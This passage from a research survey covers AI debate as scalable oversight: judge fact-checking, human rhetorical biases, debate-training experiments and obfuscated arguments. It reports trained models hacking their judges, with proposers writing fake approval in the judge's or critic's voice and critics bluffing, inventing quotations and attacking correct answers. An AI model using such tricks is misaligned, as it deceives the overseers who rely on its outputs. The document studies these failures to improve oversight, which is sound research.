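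This result supports the deflationary view, at least for labelling answers from finished models. Rebuttals might still be useful in training. For example, a critic that expects a rebuttal might be less likely to invent faults, and an experiment without training can't detect that effect.

The same commenter said that a format where the critic chooses its own stance sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with some extra structure, and argued that scalable oversight research should test the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is collaborative, and they hope to train models in both formats. For now, their results are better evidence for independent criticism than for the adversarial debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

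### When checking a few facts makes verdicts worse

A judge that checks claims for itself can still be misled by what it chooses to check. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three invented continents three times. The debaters could read a page-long description of each continent. The judge could not, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement.

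| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few questions. In a smaller test of 39 debates with 20 questions each, the larger judge made no mistakes, so the drop in performance seems to come from checking too little.

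The larger judge made most of its new errors when it checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and got a misleading answer. In one debate, it asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checking model should have answered that the text didn't address the point, but it answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest debater.

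The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's case. A better fact-checker would fix much of the first problem but not this one, because the information the judge received was accurate. In the theoretical protocols, a debater directs the judge to the step that decides the dispute, but here the judge had to find it alone.

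The low error rates with no questions are not evidence that debate works well when the text is hidden. The experiment didn't measure how often a judge would choose the right answer without a debate. Also, a model wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so the right ones may have sounded more plausible.

### Human judges and rhetorical style

A judge can also be swayed by how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal, and the judges had to decide from the debate alone.

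The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a human bias. They made some arguments longer, filled others with jargon or logical fallacies, and arranged others so that an early piece of information would carry the most weight. The changes helped the side with the truth and the other side equally often.

On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The average therefore measures the effect of tricks selected because they seemed to work, as training might also select them, rather than the effect of jargon or length in general.

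The order of speaking appeared to matter even more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so about six in ten chose the first speaker's suspect in either case. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares one pair of stories with another. Some of the difference could come from how strong the case against each suspect was.

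Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, although the people who noticed it may have been better at the task anyway. The experiment shows that style can affect verdicts after a debate, but no group read the story without a debate, so we don't know whether people would have judged better without one.

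### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater that defends a wrong answer may believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested lying in the ordinary sense of arguing for something one does not believe.

One experiment used subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. To find out what four models believed, the researchers asked each one every question five times, then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another from both sides, with the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment measured persuasion rather than the judge's accuracy.

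All four models won more often when they defended the position they had originally favoured. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lies are harder to defend. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the models' opinions. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If language models tend to have similar moral views, a debater that argues for what it believes will often be defending a position the judge already accepts.

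A second test makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, and asked which was better in several respects. For all four models, GPT-5 rated the arguments *against* the model's view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to offer more evidence and engage more with the opponent. The researchers mention that liars often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether something similar happens in AI. A simpler possibility is that models work harder on a case they find difficult to make. Either way, rewarding clear and well-supported arguments could favour the side that the debater believes is wrong.

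The models also often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own when the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with theirs. They rarely switched sides without such a description. So when a debater knows the judge's opinions, the side it chooses is poor evidence of what it believes.

When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in almost every match-up, whereas the people in the detective experiment favoured the first. Researchers can cancel out such biases by running each debate in both orders, but not in a game where a critic replies to a proposer's answer, because the critic has to go second.

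### What predicts a gain

The best predictor so far of whether debate helps the judge is how much better the critic is than the judge at recognising wrong answers. This also explains the earlier results. A debater that has read a passage hidden from the judge has a large advantage and can share the relevant information in a single quotation. When both have read the same material, the debater has an advantage only if it understands the material better, and the judge benefits only if it can follow the debater's explanation.

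Making the judge weaker widens the critic's advantage, but a judge that is too weak can't use the critic's arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this idea to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who proposed in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that the judge's success in debates about common misconceptions rose with its general ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people may be above the minimum on questions where small models are not. Debate should therefore help most when the judge is well behind the critic but can still check what the critic points out.

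Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this before using debate to reward a model. On questions with known answers, a developer would compare the critic's labels with those of a judge who sees only the answer, then check whether the judge still works through the problem when given a critique. The evidence for this test comes from a small number of model pairs. The two conditions always held or failed together in the original experiments, so nobody knows how well debate works when only one holds. The test also requires known answers, so a developer who wants to use debate on policy reports or research plans would have to run the test on other tasks and assume the result carries over.

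## What happens when models are trained to win debates

A debate format that helps a judge when the debaters are existing models without further training may stop helping once the debaters are trained to win and learn what persuades that judge. Only a few teams have trained models to debate, and most of the results date from 2026.

### The first attempts

Anthropic's first attempt, in 2023, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they argued about short stories that the judge could not read. One defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and training made it more likely to write speeches like the one that left the judge more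 confident in the debater's answer.

As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate. When the researchers trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent, its accuracy did not improve. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more words quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also worked on a different judge. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

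However, letting the debaters reply to each other did little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading, side by side, two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn each, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as debates with two.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate training improves a model's own answers, which the earlier work with assigned answers could not show. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but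 soon surpassed it.

The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the first, the judge read only the solution, as in ordinary RLAIF. In the second, it also read a critique. In the third, the reward came from the answer key, and the results give a rough ceiling for the other two.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
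| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The model scored 77.30% when it learned from the answer key and 72.63% when it learned from the judge alone, a gap of 4.67 percentage points. Debate, which added a critic, raised the score to 74.74%, recovering 2.11 points, or about 45% of the gap.

This percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, whose 95% interval extends down to 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also weren't exact repeats, since three had different limits on critique length and the fourth had a different prompt.

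The 2-point advantage at the peak also matters less than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The judge's verdicts followed the same pattern. The researchers measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. It is closely related to the acceptance gap, *J*. If a share *c* of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share *a* of all answers, then

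coefficient = *J* · √( *c*(1 − *c*) / *a*(1 − *a*) )

For example, suppose 70% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 75% of all answers, the gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.5, and the coefficient is 0.53. During training, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

#### Did the debaters go round in circles?

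A steady win rate can't rule out the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared, because both players might be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore made proposers and critics from slightly different stages of one run play each other. Critics improved for about the first 25% of training. Against the same critic, later proposers did better than earlier ones for about the first 40%. After that, neither side clearly improved, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

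Theory gives limited reassurance here. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that players can efficiently approach a form of equilibrium even when their possible moves include every sentence of a given length. But each player needs a tool that finds the best reply to its opponent's past play after adding random noise to the payoffs, and ordinary training doesn't provide one.

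### How a model learns to fool its judge

A language model judge can respond to features of a solution that are unrelated to its correctness, such as confident wording or length. If such a feature raises the score even slightly, the model being trained may end up using it in every solution.

In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to write lines in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic who had found no faults. About 90% of solutions contained such lines by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also claimed authority, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

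In one problem, a boss drops nine letters onto a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunchtime a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or it might arrive at any point while the secretary works through the others. For each set of *k* letters that could remain from the first seven, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704. The proposer's solution also included an imagined account of the critic accepting each step and the judge finding the logic clean. The real judge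 then repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

A trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas knowing how to count letters on a pile helps only with similar problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model's ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They conclude that fooling a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, so even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit it uses on all the others.

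Two simpler remedies made things worse. The researchers tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, but the model learned to fool the judge faster than before. They also asked the proposer to write short numbered steps. This lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance later fell more sharply than without them.

### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer stopped writing in other people's voices, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

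In a good example from late in training, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It correctly showed that a certain sum could not fall below about 3.62, then calculated its answer as if the sum could equal 3.62. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that no three positive numbers could produce that sum. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the proposer solved a problem about logarithms correctly, but the critic claimed that it had contradicted itself about a special case. The judge checked the solution and rejected the claim.

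The critic behaved this way under both of its prompts. One told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but the reward overrode the instruction to be honest, and by the end the critic rarely conceded under either prompt.

#### Word limits

The critic behaved acceptably only because the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques became much longer, it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

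All three limits worked. At 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models and protocols will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

A word limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge might also let a wrong solution through, because the critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. This drawback may not show up on competition problems, where a critic can often point to one bad step in a sentence or two. The right limit is also hard to choose for a task without an answer key.

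#### Turn order

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the critic's advantage to speaking second. The critic can tailor its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. The researchers see this as partly desirable because it pushes the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

They would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. But they admit that the critic fell short of this standard. It often wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

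### When a rebuttal helps

Rebuttals made little difference when Elasky and colleagues tested models that were already trained, but the DeepMind experiment suggests that rebuttals can help during training when the judge is weak.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem on its own. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to fool this judge. The judge's verdicts worsened more slowly when it saw a critique, and more slowly still when the proposer could also rebut the critique. With both, the proposer almost matched the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a critique. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, because a critique had already kept that judge's verdicts stable.

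The arguments were poor. When there was no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, the critic also used capital letters and accusations, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the proposer's first answers improved. This may be because the proposer could point out false quotations, which made bluffing less effective. The researchers call the result a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

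### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another test, the proposer's prompt told it to reach a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in its solution. As before, it scored well whenever the judge accepted its answer. At first it usually followed the instruction, and its accuracy was very low. It sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. With further training, it ignored the instruction, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with ordinary instructions.

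This happened both with and without a critic, so the recovery is mainly evidence about the power of the reward. As in the main experiment, the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the proposer's peak accuracy. The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it, but the proposer's accuracy still reached about the same peak as in an ordinary debate.

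Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. They describe the test as relatively mild. A prompt gives a model an instruction but not a lasting goal, and a model that had acquired such a goal in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Getting the truth across to the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. To find out whether it could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one version, the critic had to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's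 votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

The judge's task may also have made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. In the theoretical version of debate, finding one wrong step decides the debate. In this experiment, a solution with a wrong step could still reach the right answer, so a judge who accepted the critic's point might still have had to solve the problem itself.

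### An experiment in which the critic won

A smaller 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a more troubling outcome for the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions in a standard collection of competition problems. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in the short version of the game, and the long version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

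The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions and ended between the accuracy reached with consultancy and with training on known answers. But in the long version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly criticize every solution as incomplete or inadequate. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

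When the researchers used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the same problem developed more slowly. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so all the training methods reached similar accuracy. The size of debate's advantage is uncertain because the published curves come from one random seed and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

#### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

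A proposer can keep learning from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, provided that wrong answers lose even more often. These invented figures show how the incentive might change during training:

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Proposer's accuracy | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 85% | 45% | 0.40 | 60% | 73% |
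| Later, with a critic that attacks everything | 35% | 5% | 0.30 | 75% | 50% |
| Later, with no critic | 98% | 90% | 0.08 | 60% | 63% |
| Later, with a critic that almost always wins | 3% | 2% | 0.01 | 75% | 27% |

In the second row, the judge rejects 65% of correct answers, up from 15%, but the acceptance gap is still 0.30, so the proposer keeps improving. In the third row, the judge is right more often, but the incentive to be correct is only about a quarter as strong.

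The last row shows what can go wrong when the critic becomes too persuasive. The proposer gets almost no reward whatever it writes, so training does little to keep its answers accurate. Something like this may explain why accuracy collapsed at DeepMind when critiques had no word limit. If the judge starts rejecting more answers, a developer can tell whether training is in the second row's state or heading for the last row's only if some of the questions have known answers.

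#### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepMind's model still had to learn to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. DeepMind also used more capable models and updated all their weights.

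The length of the critiques may be just as important. The Qwen critic could write 768 tokens (over 500 words) per turn, while DeepMind's critic was limited to at most 150 words. When DeepMind removed the limit, its critic came to dominate too. The critic also spoke last in the long version of the Qwen game, whereas the proposer spoke last in DeepMind's version with a rebuttal. The two teams may have trained similar critics under different rules, but neither varied length and turn order separately enough to be sure.

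The Qwen team proposed two changes to the rules. The critic could receive a large penalty whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or both sides could make their final statements at the same time. The first change would still require someone to decide which criticisms are spurious, and if the same judge did so, the debaters could learn to fool it about that too.

### Does the critic need training at all?

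Arcadia Alignment studied the two players separately by using best-of-N instead of training. The method works like this:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its probability of answering "yes" is the solution's score for that exchange.
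3. For each solution, the calculation favours the critiques that lower the score most, as a trained critic would, and works out the average score that remains.
4. It then favours the solutions that score highest after criticism, as a trained proposer would, and checks how often they are correct.

If the *n* draws allow repeats, the item ranked *r*th from the bottom of a pool of *N* is chosen with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. For the top item out of 50 with *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The researchers can change *n* separately for the proposer and the critic without generating new text.

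A made-up example with two solutions shows why the critic's selection might not matter:

| Solution | Score without a critique | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Without a critique, the proposer would pick the wrong solution. After either an average critique or the harshest one, it would pick the correct solution.

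Arcadia Alignment found much the same pattern on 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting programming solutions that the judge rated highly made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. But selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, and selecting the best rebuttals added little.

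In a follow-up calculation, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but using the same critiques to find the most damaging one made little difference, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. This suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit of debate from several independent critiques.

A stronger critic did help in some cases, though this doesn't show in the averages. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer's program used a formula that gives an average of 6 moves for a star with two arms of one step each. A weak critic tested this case, also got 6 by mistake, and told the judge that the formula was right for it. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic gave the right figure as 4, and the judge's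 estimate dropped to zero. The correct figure is 5, so the stronger critic was right that the formula fails but miscalculated the average, and the judge reached the right verdict without noticing that mistake.

#### How much the null result shows

Training the critic may still be useful despite this result. The experiment used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter, so it could have missed a small benefit. The researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Without it, critics listed supposed flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. The results were similar on a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions, and on programming questions when the judge could reason before answering.

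The main limitation of best-of-N is that it starts afresh on every question, so it can't show what happens once a trained proposer has learned to exploit a fixed critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. They give few details of those runs, so this evidence is also thin. Both findings could be right if a fixed critic is enough at first but fails once the proposer has adapted.

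### What debate training costs

Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with debate than without it. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. Each debate also requires the model to write an extra piece of text and the judge to read a longer transcript. Both players shared one set of weights, so learning to criticise could interfere with learning to solve problems. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory required.

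Small-scale training is affordable for outside researchers. The Qwen team estimated that it costs about $2.50 per step, or $250 for 100 steps. Best-of-N was meant to be cheaper, but Arcadia Alignment needed 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question with rebuttals, because every extra turn multiplies the number of calls. That cost about $500 per question, so 28 questions would cost about $14,000. Best-of-N still saves money when researchers want to compare many levels of pressure on an expensive model, because they can reuse the same text.

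### Frozen and retrained judges in an image game

Debate might protect a judge from tricks without helping it understand anything new. A 2026 experiment with images tried to separate these effects. It used an updated version of the pixel game that Irving and colleagues played with handwritten digits. An agent sees a whole image, names what it shows, and reveals four of 36 squares to a weak judge. In a debate, an opponent chooses two of the four squares and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's answer.

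The players had no training and calculated their moves by searching ahead. The researchers controlled the pressure on the judge by making a player choose at random from its best *k* moves. The player always makes its best move when *k* is 1, and reveals squares at random when *k* equals the number of available moves.

The first judge was trained to classify images from random squares and then kept fixed. Without an opponent, the agent's answers became less accurate as it optimized its choice of squares more strongly, because it found squares that made a wrong answer look right. Accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images. Adding an opponent prevented most of this loss, and accuracy under the strongest optimization ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the level for random squares. Even at the best setting, debate beat random squares by less than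 3 points.

The researchers then kept retraining the judge on the squares the players chose, using the correct labels. Once the judge could also see the agent's answer, debate lost nearly all its advantage. On handwritten digits, the agent was correct about 94% of the time with or without an opponent. On a harder set of clothing images, it was correct 76.2% of the time in the best version of debate and 75.5% alone.

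This suggests that the opponent was useful mainly because the frozen judge had uncorrected weaknesses. The same could be true of the language model experiments, which all used judges that stayed fixed while the debaters improved. But the image game leaves out much of what debate is supposed to offer, because the players only reveal evidence and never explain it. They can't help a judge that has all the evidence but doesn't understand it. Retraining a judge with correct labels is also impossible on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

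The image game also had a problem with turn order. In one version, both players named an answer before revealing any squares, and the score depended on how much more the judge believed one answer than the other. The players often named the same answer, which made the score zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative squares. A judge that could not see their answers was right only 58% of the time on digits, slightly worse than with random squares. The researchers fixed this by making the opponent name its answer last.

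### Where the experiments agree

The 2026 experiments all give some evidence that a fixed judge is a better source of reward when the proposer has an opponent. The proposer's answers were more accurate with a critic than without one in DeepMind's main runs, in the Qwen run with the weak judge, on most of Arcadia's tasks and in the image game at full pressure. Each experiment used a different judge and optimisation method, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular set-up. In all four, however, the judge was a program and every question had a known answer.

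In the two experiments that trained language models, rewarding the critic for winning also didn't make it honest. Both critics learned to attack correct solutions and relied on forceful language. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which appeared in October, calls debate a promising way to train models but still describes stopping debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

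The most encouraging finding, that accuracy can stay near its peak through long training, comes from one lab working on one kind of mathematics. The problems and the training algorithm are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. The same runs provide the evidence that a short word limit is enough to control the critic. The sharp rise in wrongful rejections comes from a single seed of the Qwen experiment, although DeepMind's runs without a word limit make it more believable.

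The least settled question is whether training the critic helps, since Arcadia's results and DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest opposite answers. A team could test this by training one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a critic that keeps learning, with the same judge and word limit, and continuing both runs well past the point where accuracy first peaks.

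## Arguments whose flaw no one can find

The training experiments used competition problems, programs and puzzles, where a capable critic can often identify the step that went wrong. On harder questions, a critic may detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, and the debater that made the argument may be unable to find it either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by giving debaters unlimited computing power, and doubly-efficient debate does so by making the proposer write out every step.

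### What the dishonest debaters learned

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

The dishonest side found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

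- Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points. The new rules made each side list its claims, and the debate then continued on one of them.
- They made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later. The researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.
- They kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended. The researchers charged a small part of the debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.
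- They exaggerated probabilities. If a claim had a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater said 99.99%, the judge would prefer the exaggerated figure 98% of the time. The researchers began scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

The researchers found no remedy for one further tactic. A debater defending a false answer picked a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then argued that this claim was true and that it implied the answer. By doing the same for each new claim, the debater built a large argument with a few false steps, and neither side knew where they were.

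The honest debater could only reply that every step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, so the experiments show only that the tactic worked on these debaters.

### One false statement in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. It then says that F follows from two statements:

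- A
- If A, then F

An "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The first statement is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The honest debater knows that one of them must be false, but can't tell which without determining whether A is true.

The dishonest debater can split both statements again in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. This gives four statements, and exactly one of them is false:

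| The facts | The false statement |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false and B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true and C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true and C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each case has a 25% chance. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. The critic in the invoice game could find one wrong addition among 1,024 because it had done the sum itself and knew which half contained the error. Here the critic has to guess at each of the ten splits, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement in any one debate. It would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding the error.

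Reading all 1,024 statements would be quicker. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about debate in general, arguing that if there is enough time to check that many steps, both sides can write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human check them.

### Why the judge can't reject every long argument

A true answer may also need a long argument that fails if any step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two of their own honest arguments. These parts covered less than half of each argument but already contained about 30 statements. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

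An opponent who can't find the flaw in an argument can still say that it must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees nearly the same debate whether the argument is true or false. One side says the steps are reliable, the other says one of them probably isn't, and neither can point to a particular mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the true argument and almost certainly correct in the false one. Accepting both arguments breaks soundness, and rejecting both breaks completeness.

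One reader suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to explain. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it to a novice. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

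### Does the problem depend on factoring being hard?

The standard computational example uses the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime and support this with two statements, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false. If it could reliably tell which, it could find a factor by repeating the procedure with different values of X.

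The example therefore assumes, as the RSA encryption system does, that no efficient method can factor such numbers. This assumption is unproven, but the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still described factoring as having no known polynomial-time algorithm.

A fast factoring method would remove only this example. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved a limit on debate that does not assume any problem is hard to compute. The limit concerns how many human judgments it takes to find an error when conclusions are sensitive to their supporting claims.

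Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. Failing to find an error would then be strong evidence for the proof but very weak evidence for the claim that there are no factors. Their physics arguments worried them more because the true and false ones did not differ in such an obvious way.

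### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which the critic can win without finding the error. One model, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small payment that is larger on average when the estimator agrees with it.
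2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few parts, with an agreed rule for how the parts decide the whole.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how the truth of one part affects the others.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the whole claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
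5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. At the end, a human judges the last claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the truth.

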